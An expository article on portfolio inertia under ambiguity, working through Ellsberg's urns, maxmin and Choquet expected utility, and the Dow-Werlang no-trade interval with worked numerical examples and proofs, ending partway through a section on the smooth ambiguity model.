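# Portfolio inertia and no-trade intervals under maxmin expected utility

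## What are multiple priors, and what does ordinary theory say about buying and selling?

Portfolio inertia means holding the same position in an asset while its price moves within some range. When that position is zero, the range is called a no-trade interval. At any price inside it, the investor neither buys the asset nor sells it short, which would mean selling units she does not own and must deliver later. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, derived such an interval for an investor who dislikes not knowing the probabilities she faces. Under ordinary expected utility theory, an investor weighs outcomes by a single set of probabilities and would hold nothing at only one price.

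Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and nothing otherwise. A dealer offers to sell a woman the ticket for 45 cents, and she declines. He then offers to buy the same ticket from her for 45 cents, which means she would receive the money now and owe him $1 if the ball is red. She declines that too, and she also refuses both trades at 50 cents and at 55. If she thought that red had probability q, the ticket would be worth 100q cents to her on average, and she should buy below that price and sell above it. She could refuse both trades only at a price of exactly 100q cents, so no single value of q can explain her refusals at all three prices.

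### Ellsberg's two urns

The usual explanation starts from the difference between risk and ambiguity. *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion* (Epstein, 1999) describes risk as a situation in which a person can attach probabilities to the events that matter to her, as with a fair coin, and ambiguity as one in which her information is too imprecise for that. Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921, but many economists doubted that it affected behavior, because someone with no statistics about an event might still bet as if she had assigned it a probability.

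Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, proposed a test. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio: there may be anything from 0 to 100 red ones. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. Every bet pays $100 if it wins and $0 if it loses, and the person answers four questions:

- Would she rather bet on red or on black, with a ball from Urn I?
- Would she rather bet on red or on black, with a ball from Urn II?
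- If she must bet on red, which urn does she want?
- If she must bet on black, which urn does she want?

Most of the people Ellsberg asked were indifferent between betting on red and betting on black within each urn, but preferred Urn II to Urn I for a bet on either colour. No single prior (a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, held before new information arrives) fits those answers. Let r be the probability of red in Urn I. Choosing Urn II for red implies that r is below 1/2, while choosing it for black implies that 1 − r is below 1/2, so that r is above 1/2. Attitudes to money cannot reconcile the answers with a single prior, because every bet has the same two payoffs.

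Ellsberg acknowledged that he had gathered these answers informally, but he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. When people first saw a sample of two balls from Urn I, one red and one black, they were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but the pattern remained. Several people who knew the axioms of rational choice well, including Leonard Savage, who had written them, kept their answers after reviewing the conflict between the two. A small minority preferred Urn I for both colours, which is equally inconsistent with a single prior.

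In *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, Whelan (2025) shows that choosing Urn II does not reduce the variance of a bet. People who choose it often say they are only avoiding risk, which is wrong if risk means variance. Suppose the chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The variance of a $1 bet averages 0.16 within the two cases, and the spread between the cases adds 0.09, for a total of 0.25. A bet with a known 0.5 chance of winning has the same variance. For any bet with only two payoffs, doubt about the odds does not change the variance if the average probability of winning stays the same. Whelan allows that some people may misjudge this, in which case part of what economists call ambiguity aversion is a mistake about risk.

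Ellsberg thought that choice depends on payoffs, likelihoods, and how good the information about the likelihoods is. He called weakness in that information ambiguity, and tied it to the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the evidence. He also noted that a person facing ambiguity is rarely in complete ignorance. In another of his examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of red is 1/3, the chance of black is some number λ between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of yellow is 2/3 − λ. A person betting on a draw from this urn can rule out most distributions, but a family of reasonable ones remains.

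### Valuing a bet by its worst prior

That family is a set of priors. A *state* is a full description of everything relevant that the decision maker does not know; exactly one state is true, and she cannot influence which one. An *act* is an option that assigns an outcome to every state. Her *exposure* is how much her final payoff depends on which state occurs. If she has money in a safe account and no bets, she has no exposure. Buying a ticket on red would expose her to the colour of the ball.

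Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared as a journal article in 1989, gave the rule its standard form. A person with utility function u and set of priors C values an act f at

V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C },

where E_P is the expectation under the prior P. She computes the expected utility of f under every prior in the set, keeps the lowest figure, and chooses the act whose lowest figure is highest. Hence the name maxmin expected utility.

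Take a woman who puts the chance of red in Urn I somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and measure utility in dollars. For the $100 bet on red,

V = min { 100q : 0.4 ≤ q ≤ 0.6 } = 40.

The bet on black is worth 100(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is also 40. A bet on either colour from Urn II is worth 50. The rule reproduces all four common answers by using a prior of 0.4 for red when she values the bet on red and 0.6 for red when she values the bet on black. She does not believe that either colour is unlikely.

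The size of C greatly affects what she will pay for a bet, and the physical facts about the urn do not determine it. If she admitted every composition from 0 to 100 red balls, the worst case for each bet would be a certain loss, so she would pay nothing for a ticket on either colour. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead derive C from choices. They show that a person's preferences satisfy a list of axioms exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors represent them by the formula above. The set is unique unless she is indifferent among all options.

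Two of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms depart from ordinary theory, and both concern hedging, or offsetting one exposure with another. Under expected utility, if an investor prefers act f to act g and both are mixed in the same proportion with any third act, she must prefer the mixture containing f. Certainty-independence requires this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state, because an act whose outcome varies might hedge f or g but not both. Uncertainty aversion says that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

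In the urn example, a mixture can help her. If she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from Urn I, she has an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. That is worth 50 to her, though each bet alone was worth 40. In his questions, Ellsberg never let people pick both a colour and an urn freely, and he remarked in a footnote that if they could, a coin might affect their choices.

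### Capacities and the link to Dow and Werlang

Dow and Werlang used a different representation of ambiguity, Choquet expected utility, which replaces the set of priors with a single function called a *capacity*. A capacity v assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one, and never assigns an event a smaller number than any part of that event. Probabilities have these properties too, but the capacities of two mutually exclusive events need not add up to the capacity of their union. In the urn example, v(red) = v(black) = 0.4, and the missing 0.2 reflects how little she knows.

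A capacity is *convex* if, for all events A and B,

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

With only two states, this requires only that their capacities sum to at most 1. The *core* of v is the set of probability distributions that give every event at least as much as v does. For the urn, a distribution in the core must give red and black at least 0.4 each, so the core consists of all distributions with a chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6.

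Since the numbers do not add up, an ordinary weighted average will not do, and the theory uses the *Choquet integral*. Suppose that an act pays a in one state and a larger amount b in the other. Its Choquet integral is

a + (b − a) × v(the state that pays b).

The investor counts the smaller payoff in full and weights only the extra by the capacity of the state that pays it. *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) uses an example from Sujoy Mukerji and Jean-Marc Tallon in which an asset X pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H, with capacities v(L) = 0.3 and v(H) = 0.4. The Choquet integral of X is 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.8.

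The worst-case rule gives the same number. The core of this capacity contains every distribution in which H has a chance between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected payoff is 1 plus twice that chance, so its minimum is 1.8, at a chance of 0.4. David Schmeidler proved that whenever v is convex, the Choquet integral of any payoff equals its minimum expectation over the core of v. An investor with a convex capacity is therefore a maxmin investor whose set of priors is the core. Asano (2004) observes in *Portfolio Inertia under Ambiguity* that convexity connects the two theories. With a convex capacity, Dow and Werlang's theorem can be read as a statement about worst cases.

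Choquet expected utility with a convex capacity is a special case of maxmin expected utility, but the converse fails because a set of priors need not be the core of a convex capacity. This requires at least three states, since with two states any closed interval of probabilities is such a core. Take an investor whose set consists of the distributions (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and all mixtures of them, and an asset that pays 0, 10 and 5 in the three states. Her worst expected payoff is 5. The capacity that assigns each event its lowest probability in her set is convex, but it gives a Choquet integral of 4.5, because its core also contains distributions outside her set, such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

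Convexity also matches a dislike of ambiguity less closely than the urn example suggests. Epstein gives capacities for a three-colour urn in which the chance of one colour is known. A convex capacity there goes with a preference for the *ambiguous* bets, while a non-convex one produces Ellsberg's pattern.

### Short selling and Arrow's single price

Ignoring interest and fees, a buyer who pays p for a unit of an asset and later receives its payoff X gains X − p. A short seller borrows a unit, sells it for p, and must later return a unit or its value, so she gains p − X. If the asset that pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H has a price of 2, the buyer loses 1 in L and gains 1 in H. The short seller gains 1 in L and loses 1 in H, because she owes most when the asset pays most. In the ticket example, the woman who declined to sell a ticket she did not have was declining a short sale.

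Kenneth Arrow worked out in 1965 what an expected utility maximiser does with such an asset. Let her have riskless wealth W, a single prior P, and a smooth, increasing utility function u that is concave, meaning that an extra dollar is worth less to her the richer she is. She chooses a number of units n, positive for buying and negative for selling short, to make

E_P[u(W + n(X − p))]

as large as possible. The rate at which this changes as she moves away from n = 0 is

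u′(W) × (E_P[X] − p).

The factor u′(W), the value to her of an extra dollar, stands outside the expectation because her wealth at n = 0 is the same in every state. It is positive, so the sign depends only on the price. If p is below the expected payoff she gains from buying a little; if p is above it she gains from selling a little short. Only at p = E_P[X] does she do best by staying at zero. (A risk-neutral investor, who cares about expected money alone, is indifferent at that price among all positions.)

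Risk aversion affects how much she trades, but not whether she trades. Suppose she thinks L and H equally likely, which makes the expected payoff 2, and has wealth of 10 and logarithmic utility. At a price of 1.9 her best position is about one unit bought, and at 2.1 it is about one unit sold short. A more risk-averse investor would trade less but would still trade, because the expected gain grows in proportion to the position while the loss from bearing risk grows with its square. At 1.9, buying a tenth of a unit brings an expected gain of 0.01 and a loss from bearing risk of roughly 0.0005. Billot, Mukerji and Tallon (2019), in *Market Allocations under Ambiguity*, express this by calling a decision maker under expected utility locally risk neutral.

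The two thresholds coincide because, under a single prior, the two sides of a trade have equal and opposite values. If she expects to receive 2 from owning the asset, she expects to pay 2 from owing it. This symmetry fails under a capacity with v(L) = 0.3 and v(H) = 0.4. Owning the asset is then worth 1.8, but owing it means paying 3 in H and 1 in L, and the Choquet integral of those payments is −3 + 2 × 0.3 = −2.4.

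Under expected utility theory, a trading cost such as a broker's commission can create a gap between the buying and selling prices. Asano considers such costs too small to explain portfolio inertia among institutional investors.

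## How does worst-case evaluation produce a range of prices without trade?

A maxmin investor uses one prior when she considers buying an asset and a different one when she considers selling it short. A buyer's worst case is a prior under which the asset pays little on average. A short seller's worst case is a prior under which it pays a lot, because she must hand over whatever it pays. The smallest expected payoff over her set of priors is the asset's *lower expectation*, and the largest is its *upper expectation*. With C for the set of priors and X for the payoff,

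E_min[X] = min { E_P[X] : P in C },

E_max[X] = max { E_P[X] : P in C }.

An investor with maxmin expected utility buys an asset only below its lower expectation and sells it short only above its upper expectation. The prices in between form the no-trade interval. If she puts the chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6, a ticket that pays $1 if red is drawn has a lower expectation of 40 cents and an upper expectation of 60 cents, so she won't buy it or sell it short at 45, 50 or 55 cents.

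### The theorem and its proof

Dow and Werlang proved this for an investor with a convex capacity. In Chateauneuf and Ventura's version, she has riskless wealth W > 0 and a twice differentiable, increasing, concave utility function u, and she can trade an asset X at a positive price p. If she is risk averse, she buys when p is below the Choquet integral of X and sells short when p is above minus the Choquet integral of −X. Because the capacity is convex, these two numbers are the lower and upper expectations of X over its core. A risk-neutral investor follows the same rule but is indifferent at the two end prices, so she may trade there.

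The proof is no harder for an arbitrary closed, convex set of priors. Let n be the number of units she holds, positive if she bought them and negative if she sold them short. Her final wealth is W + n(X − p), which she values at

V(n) = min { E_P[u(W + n(X − p))] : P in C }.

At n = 0 this equals u(W) under every prior. To see whether a small trade improves on it, note that for small n her utility in each state is close to

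u(W) + n × u′(W) × (X − p).

If the payoff is bounded, the error in this approximation shrinks faster than n, uniformly across all priors. The slopes of V at zero therefore equal those of the approximation's worst-case value.

*Buying.* When n is positive, the worst prior is the one with the lowest expected payoff. As she starts to buy, V changes at the rate

u′(W) × (E_min[X] − p).

This is positive only if the price is below the lower expectation.

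*Selling short.* When n is negative, the ranking of the priors reverses, and the worst prior is the one with the highest expected payoff. The slope of V on this side of zero is

u′(W) × (E_max[X] − p).

A short sale moves n downwards, so it raises V only if this slope is negative, which requires a price above the upper expectation.

*Larger trades.* If p lies between the two expectations, no small trade helps her. Large ones do not help either, because V is concave: expected utility is concave in n under each prior, and a minimum of concave functions is concave. A concave function that does not rise on leaving a point in either direction cannot rise further out. If p lies outside the two expectations, one of the slopes gives her a small trade that raises V. Zero is therefore an optimal position exactly when

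E_min[X] ≤ p ≤ E_max[X].

A shorter argument also shows why she doesn't trade at prices inside the interval. Since C is convex, the expected payoffs under its priors fill the whole range from the lower to the upper expectation, so under at least one prior the expected payoff equals the price. Under that prior, every position, long or short, has an expected gain of zero, so with concave utility its expected utility is at most u(W). Its worst-case expected utility over C can't be higher than that, so no position is better than not trading.

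Both arguments rely on her starting with the same wealth W in every state. Otherwise u′(W) would not factor out of the expectation, and the expectation of u(W) would depend on the prior. Other assumptions matter less. Chateauneuf and Ventura require u to be differentiable only once, and they allow negative payoffs, negative prices and some capacities that are not convex.

The theorem also applies to insurance if prices can be negative. An insurer receives a premium for taking on a payoff X that is never positive, which amounts to buying X at a negative price. She agrees only if the premium exceeds −E_min[X]. If the loss is $100 and she puts its chance between 2% and 5%, she requires a premium of more than $5, whereas an insurer with a single estimate of 3.5% would accept a little over $3.50.

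### An asset that pays 1 or 3

*Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Financial Markets* (Mukerji and Tallon 2001) illustrates the theorem with an asset that pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H. With v(L) = 0.3 and v(H) = 0.4, the probability of H ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 across the investor's priors. Her lower and upper expectations of the payoff are 1.8 and 2.4, so she does not trade at prices between them.

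Suppose her utility is linear and the price is 2.1. The worst expected result of buying a unit is 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3, and the worst expected result of selling one short is 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3. At a price of 2, these results are −0.2 and −0.4. Doing nothing yields zero under every prior, and Mukerji and Tallon point out that ambiguity affects the value of every position except zero.

A unit owned and a unit owed cancel exactly, but she values the first at 1.8 and the second at −2.4, for a total of −0.6. The shortfall of 0.6 equals the width of the no-trade interval and arises because she values each position separately, under its own worst prior. There would be no shortfall for two payoffs that rise and fall together across the states, because the same prior would be the worst for both.

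For an asset with two possible payoffs, the width of the no-trade interval is the gap between the payoffs times the ambiguity of the event that determines which one is paid. Mukerji and Tallon measure an event's ambiguity as 1 minus the capacities of the event and its complement. Here the ambiguity is 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is also the width of her range of probabilities for H. The payoffs differ by 2, so the interval is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 wide.

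More aversion to ambiguity widens the interval, as Dow and Werlang (1988) report in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, the working paper that preceded their article. In *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, Epstein and Schneider (2010) call one investor more ambiguity averse than another when they have the same utility function and the first investor's set of priors contains the second's. Under maxmin, the wider interval follows almost immediately, because adding priors can only lower the minimum and raise the maximum. If the investor in the example widened her range for the chance of H to 0.2 to 0.8, she would not trade between 1.4 and 2.6. If she allowed every chance from 0 to 1, she would not trade at any price between 1 and 3, and would trade only when offered a guaranteed profit.

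Outside the interval she trades as an expected utility investor would who held the relevant worst prior. Let her have wealth of 10 and logarithmic utility. At a price of 1.6, a buyer loses 0.6 per unit in L and gains 1.4 in H, and the worst prior for any purchase gives H a chance of 0.4. She therefore maximises

0.6 × ln(10 − 0.6n) + 0.4 × ln(10 + 1.4n),

which leads her to buy about 2.38 units. At 2.6 she considers a short sale, for which the worst chance of H is 0.7, and she sells about 3.13 units. The table sets her positions beside those of an expected utility investor with the same wealth and utility who gives H a chance of 0.55, in the middle of her range.

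| Price | Maxmin investor, chance of H from 0.4 to 0.7 | Expected utility investor, chance of H = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | buys 2.38 | buys 5.95 |
| 1.7 | buys 1.10 | buys 4.40 |
| 1.8 | no position | buys 3.13 |
| 2.0 | no position | buys 1.00 |
| 2.1 | no position | no position |
| 2.2 | no position | sells 1.04 |
| 2.4 | no position | sells 3.57 |
| 2.5 | sells 1.33 | sells 5.33 |
| 2.6 | sells 3.13 | sells 7.81 |

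Her position changes continuously at the ends of the interval. At 1.79, she buys only about a tenth of a unit. But she does not trade at any price between 1.8 and 2.4, while the other investor goes from buying three units to shorting more than three and a half over the same range.

Greater risk aversion would make her trades smaller but would not move the ends of the interval, because u enters the two slopes only through the positive factor u′(W). With the more risk-averse utility function −1/w, where w is final wealth, she would buy about 1.15 units instead of 2.38 at a price of 1.6, and she would still begin buying at 1.8. Asano also finds that the no-trade range does not depend on the investor's attitude to risk.

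### Why risk aversion alone gives no interval

At a price of 2.1 and with linear utility, V(n) equals W minus 0.3 times the size of the position, whether she buys or sells. Its graph has a sharp peak at zero, called a *kink*, where the slopes for buying and selling differ. A risk-averse investor with a single prior and a fair price also does best at zero, but her graph is rounded at the top, and a slight change in price shifts the peak to one side.

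The shape of the peak depends on how fast the cost of trading grows. Take 2.1, the expected payoff when H has a chance of 0.55, as the benchmark. The cost of ambiguity is the amount by which the worst expected payoff falls short of it, which is 0.3 per unit. The cost of risk under the single prior is roughly half the variance of the gamble divided by wealth, if utility is logarithmic. The payoff has a variance of 0.99, so with wealth of 10 a position of n units costs about 0.05 × n². The two costs are then:

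| Units held | Cost of ambiguity | Cost of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.000005 |

The expected gain from a favourable price also grows in proportion to n, so it always exceeds the cost of risk if the trade is small enough, but it may not exceed the cost of ambiguity. At a price of 2, the expected gain is 0.1 per unit and the cost of ambiguity is 0.3 per unit, so buying less does not help. Buying becomes worthwhile only when the price is below 1.8, which is 0.3 below the benchmark.

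Economists call these two kinds of cost first-order and second-order. *First order versus second order risk aversion* (Segal and Spivak, 1990) introduced the distinction for gambles with known probabilities. The *risk premium* of a gamble with an average gain of zero is the most a person would pay to avoid it. *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* (Segal and Spivak, 1996) defines a person as first-order risk averse if, when the stakes are scaled by a small number t, the premium is proportional to t. It also links this property to a failure of differentiability, of which a kink is the simplest case.

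Expected utility with a smooth utility function gives only second-order risk aversion. Epstein and Zin (1990), in *'First-order' risk aversion*, explain that the premium for a small gamble is then proportional to its variance, which shrinks with the square of the stakes. They credit the explanation to John Pratt, who noted in 1964 that a smooth utility function is nearly linear over a small range of wealth. The argument requires smoothness at the investor's current wealth, since a kink there would produce a no-trade interval even with a single prior.

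Billot and colleagues apply the distinction to ambiguity. An investor who starts without exposure demands a premium to take on an ambiguous asset, and under maxmin that premium is first-order. In the example, the ambiguity premium stays at 0.3 per unit however few units she buys, while the risk premium per unit falls towards zero as she buys fewer.

Epstein and Schneider work out the same contrast for an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset and a stock. She knows the variance s² of the stock's return, but knows only that its *premium*, here the expected return above the safe rate, lies between m − x and m + x. If she has logarithmic utility and puts a share y of her wealth into the stock, she chooses y to maximise, to a close approximation, the worst value of

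y × (premium) − ½ × s² × y².

If m is greater than x, even the lowest premium is positive, and she invests the share (m − x)/s². If m + x is negative, she sells short, with y = (m + x)/s². If the range of premiums includes zero, she holds none of the stock.

Suppose m is 4% and the standard deviation is 20%, so s² is 0.04. Without ambiguity, she puts all her wealth into the stock. If she is unsure of the premium by 3 percentage points either way, she puts in a quarter. If she is unsure by 4 points or more, she puts in nothing. Doubling the standard deviation to 40%, with no ambiguity, also cuts her share to a quarter, but no amount of volatility would bring it to zero. Epstein and Schneider explain that this is because ambiguity about the mean works like a change in the mean, not like a higher variance.

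### Several assets at once

With more than one asset, an investor may trade even when each price lies within that asset's own no-trade interval. In Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, an investor might put the chance of black between 1/6 and 1/2. The chance of yellow is 2/3 minus the chance of black, so it has the same range. A $1 ticket on either colour, offered alone, has a no-trade interval from about 17 to 50 cents.

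Suppose a dealer now offers both tickets at 30 cents each. She would not trade either one alone. But a black ticket and a yellow ticket together cost 60 cents and pay $1 unless the ball is red, and she knows the chance of winning is 2/3. Under every prior in her set, the pair has an expected profit of nearly 7 cents, so she buys at least a small amount of it. The black ticket *hedges* the yellow one because it pays if the ball is black, when the yellow ticket pays nothing.

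Azevedo, Pinheiro and colleagues found the general condition. In *Who Would Invest Only in the Risk-Free Asset?* (Azevedo, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2016), a maxmin investor keeps all her wealth in the safe asset if and only if some single prior in her set makes every price fair at the same time. For trading at one date, with the safe interest rate set to zero, the prices at which she holds no risky asset are exactly the lists of expected payoffs

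{ (E_P[X₁], ..., E_P[X_k]) : P in C },

where k is the number of risky assets. With one asset this set is the interval of Dow and Werlang. For the two tickets it contains only pairs of prices that add up to 66⅔ cents, so she would stay out at 30 and 36⅔ cents, but not at 30 and 30.

One half of the proof is the fair-gamble argument used above for a single asset. If some prior in C makes every price fair, no portfolio has a positive expected gain under that prior, so no portfolio improves her worst case.

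The other half is to show that such a prior exists whenever the riskless portfolio is best. Azevedo and colleagues use a minimax theorem, which shows that under their assumptions the investor's worst-case value is the same whether she chooses her portfolio before or after an opponent picks the prior that is worst for her. If the riskless portfolio is best, that value is u(W), so some prior limits her to u(W) even if she chooses her portfolio after seeing it. An expected utility investor with that one prior would therefore also hold nothing risky. By Arrow's argument, such an investor trades any asset whose price differs from its expected payoff, so every price must be fair under that prior.

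The theorem needs stronger assumptions than the single-asset result. Azevedo and colleagues require a strictly concave utility function whose slope becomes infinite as wealth approaches zero and falls to zero as wealth grows. They also limit how utility behaves at very high wealth. Logarithmic utility meets these conditions, but linear utility does not. A risk-neutral investor still has no reason to trade when some prior makes all prices fair, but a zero position may be only one of several best positions.

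The set of priors must also be convex and, in a technical sense, compact, which ensures that a worst prior exists. Convexity does not restrict her behaviour, because adding all the mixtures of her priors leaves every worst case unchanged, but it does affect the wording of the result. An investor who considered only two chances for H, 0.4 and 0.7, would have the same interval from 1.8 to 2.4, but a price of 2.1 would be fair only under a mixture of her two priors.

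Finally, no prior in the set may allow *arbitrage*, a trade that cannot lose and might win. This assumption excludes an investor whose set contains every probability of H from 0 to 1, because under the prior that gives H probability 0, the asset is certain to pay 1 and selling it short at 2 is a sure profit. She still doesn't trade at 2, because her set also contains the prior that makes 2 a fair price. The part of the proof about fair gambles does not need the no-arbitrage assumption.

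Azevedo and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous trading. The condition is then that, under at least one prior in the set, no permitted trading strategy raises expected wealth. A strategy is permitted if it never takes the investor's wealth below zero. This general version also needs technical conditions that vary by market model.

In one special case, she can judge each asset separately. Epstein and Schneider consider stocks with uncorrelated returns, where the premium on each can lie anywhere in its own range regardless of the others. She then invests in the stocks whose range of premiums excludes zero and avoids the rest. This differs from the urn, where a low chance of black implied a high chance of yellow, so buying both tickets removed the ambiguity.

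Spreading money across such stocks reduces variance but not ambiguity. If she divides her investment equally among 100 of them, all with the same variance, the variance of the total falls to a hundredth of a single stock's. The worst premium on the total does not improve, because her set of priors includes one under which every stock has its lowest premium at once. With premiums that average 4% and might be 5 points higher or lower, the worst case is −1% whether she holds one stock or a hundred, so she buys none.

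## Which kinds of preference produce the interval, and which do not?

Whether an investor has a no-trade interval depends on whether the value of a position has a kink at zero. Dow and Werlang assumed a convex capacity, and the proof for a general set of priors assumes an investor who judges every position by its worst case, but weaker assumptions are enough. Some investors have an interval even when they know all the probabilities. Others make the choices that Ellsberg observed, but there is only one price at which they hold nothing.

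### The weakest condition on a capacity

Asano replaced convexity with *super-additivity*, which requires only that the capacities of two mutually exclusive events never add up to more than the capacity of their union. His example concerns the stock of a company that does business in Japan and the United States. An investor can put a probability on good economic conditions in each country, but she won't judge how the two are correlated, so she has no probability for good conditions in both. Her capacity for any event is the highest probability she can give to an event contained in it. This capacity, called an inner measure, is always super-additive but may not be convex.

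Suppose an investor gives good conditions a probability of 0.5 in Japan and 0.6 in the United States. The stock pays 40 if conditions are good in both countries, 30 if they are good only in the United States, 20 if they are good only in Japan, and 10 if they are good in neither. Good conditions in both countries have a capacity of 0, and good conditions in at least one have a capacity of 0.6. These two capacities add up to 0.6, but convexity would require at least 1.1, the sum of 0.5 and 0.6. She still has a no-trade interval, because she buys only below 22 and sells short only above 31.

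The stock pays 10, plus 20 if conditions are good in the United States, plus 10 if they are good in Japan, so its expected payoff is 27 whatever the correlation. A maxmin investor who allowed for every possible correlation would have a single price of 27. Asano's investor stays out between 22 and 31 because the Choquet integral uses the capacity of "good in both countries". She does not know the probability of that event, but it does not affect the expected payoff. If the capacity is not convex, a Choquet investor may therefore refuse trades that look favourable under every distribution consistent with what she knows.

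Asano also proves that an investor who can assign probabilities to more events never has a wider interval than one who can assign them to fewer. If the investor in the example decided that conditions in the two countries were independent, she would have a probability for every event, and her interval would shrink to the single price of 27. Asano uses this result to explain why some investors trade at prices where others do not.

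Chateauneuf and Ventura found the weakest condition. For an investor with Choquet preferences and a differentiable, increasing utility function, the no-trade interval exists if and only if her utility is concave and, for every event A,

v(A) + v(not A) ≤ 1.

A ticket that pays $1 if A occurs shows why the inequality is necessary. With small stakes, an investor buys the ticket below v(A) dollars and sells it short above 1 − v(not A) dollars. If the two capacities summed to more than 1, her buying price would exceed her selling price, and at prices in between she would want to take either side of the trade.

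The inequality is also enough to put the two prices in the right order for every other asset, because the Choquet integral treats an asset as a stack of such tickets. Let the payoff rise through several levels, and let Aᵢ be the event that it reaches level i. The gap between the selling and buying prices is then the sum, over all levels, of

(step up to level i) × (1 − v(Aᵢ) − v(not Aᵢ)).

For the company's stock, every step is 10, and the missing capacity is 0.4 at the first step, 0 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The gap is 10 × (0.4 + 0 + 0.5) = 9, as before.

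The condition is weaker than super-additivity. Suppose an urn has three colours, and each colour has a capacity of 0.3 and each pair of colours a capacity of 0.5. The capacities of two single colours add up to 0.6, more than the capacity of the pair, so the capacity is not super-additive. But the capacities of a colour and its complement add up to 0.8, which is less than 1, so a $1 ticket on any colour still has a no-trade interval, from 30 to 50 cents.

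Chateauneuf and Ventura also state the condition in terms of behaviour. An investor with Choquet preferences has the interval exactly when she is attracted to perfect hedging and likes to diversify among comonotone payoffs, which rise and fall together across the states. *Attraction to perfect hedging* means that if some mixture of two payoffs yields the same amount in every state, she likes that amount at least as much as the worse of the two. Buying an asset and selling it short at the same price are such a pair, since half of one and half of the other always yields zero. She therefore likes zero at least as much as one of the two trades, so she can't prefer both to not trading.

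*Preference for comonotone diversification* means that if she is indifferent between two comonotone payoffs, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either. Such payoffs cannot hedge each other, so the condition concerns her attitude to wealth. For Choquet preferences, it is equivalent to concave utility. Together the two conditions are weaker than Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion.

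### The same interval with known probabilities

An investor can satisfy all of these conditions without perceiving any ambiguity. Under *rank-dependent utility*, she has a single probability distribution P but distorts it with an increasing function f, so that her capacity for an event A is f(P(A)). The condition on her capacity then becomes

f(q) + f(1 − q) ≤ 1

for every probability q.

If f(q) = q², for example, she gives an event with a known chance of 1/2 a weight of only 1/4. Offered a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, she buys it below 25 cents and sells it short above 75 cents. Her capacity is convex, so she satisfies Dow and Werlang's assumptions. But if she thinks red has a chance of 1/2 in both of Ellsberg's urns, she is indifferent between the two bets on red.

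Mukerji and Tallon (2003), in *Ellsberg's 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*, point out that several other theories also produce a no-trade interval. One is disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what a gamble is worth to the investor. All these theories allow first-order risk aversion, and in all of them the investor is *probabilistically sophisticated*, meaning that she ranks bets as if every event had an ordinary probability. A no-trade interval therefore does not by itself show that an investor perceives ambiguity.

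### Adding the best case

A maxmin investor attends only to the worst prior. Under *alpha-maxmin expected utility*, she gives some weight to the best one too. The value of a position is

α × (lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over C),

where α is between 0 and 1, and α = 1 is ordinary maxmin.

Suppose again that she starts with the same wealth W in every state. As she begins to buy, the value changes at the rate

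u′(W) × (α E_min[X] + (1 − α) E_max[X] − p).

For a short sale the worst and best priors change places, and the slope is

u′(W) × (α E_max[X] + (1 − α) E_min[X] − p).

She buys if the first slope is positive and sells short if the second is negative. When α is above 1/2, this leaves an interval of width

(2α − 1) × (E_max[X] − E_min[X]).

The asset that pays 1 or 3 has lower and upper expectations of 1.8 and 2.4. With α = 0.6, the buying price is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 2.04 and the selling price is 2.16. Putting 40% of the weight on the best case therefore removes four fifths of the interval from 1.8 to 2.4. Larger trades do not help the investor at prices inside the smaller interval. A concave utility function lies below its tangent at W, so a large trade is worth no more than the slopes at zero trade imply.

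At α = 1/2 the interval shrinks to a single price, 2.1. Below 1/2, the investor's buying threshold is higher than her short-selling threshold. With α = 0.4, she wants to buy at any price below 2.16 and sell short at any price above 2.04, so at 2.1 she would make either trade. So whether real investors should show an interval depends on their α, which experimenters have tried to estimate.

### Models with no kink

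Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced the *smooth ambiguity model* in 2005. Their investor has a set of priors and also a belief μ about how likely each prior is to be correct. She computes her expected utility under each prior, applies an increasing, concave function φ to the result, and takes the average. With finitely many priors, a position of n units is worth

V(n) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(W + n(X − p))]).

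The curvature of φ represents her dislike of ambiguity. In *Trading Ambiguity: A Tale of Two Heterogeneities*, this means that if two portfolios have the same average expected utility across the priors, she prefers the one whose expected utility varies less from prior to prior. This accounts for Ellsberg's pattern, because a bet on the urn with unknown contents has a different expected utility for each possible composition.

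At n = 0, her expected utility is u(W) under every prior. The slope of φ is therefore the same for all of them and can stand outside the average, as u′(W) does in Arrow's argument. The slope of V at zero is

φ′(u(W)) × u′(W) × (Σ μ(P) E_P[X] − p).

It is the same for buying and for selling short, and it is zero only when the price equals the average of the expected payoffs.

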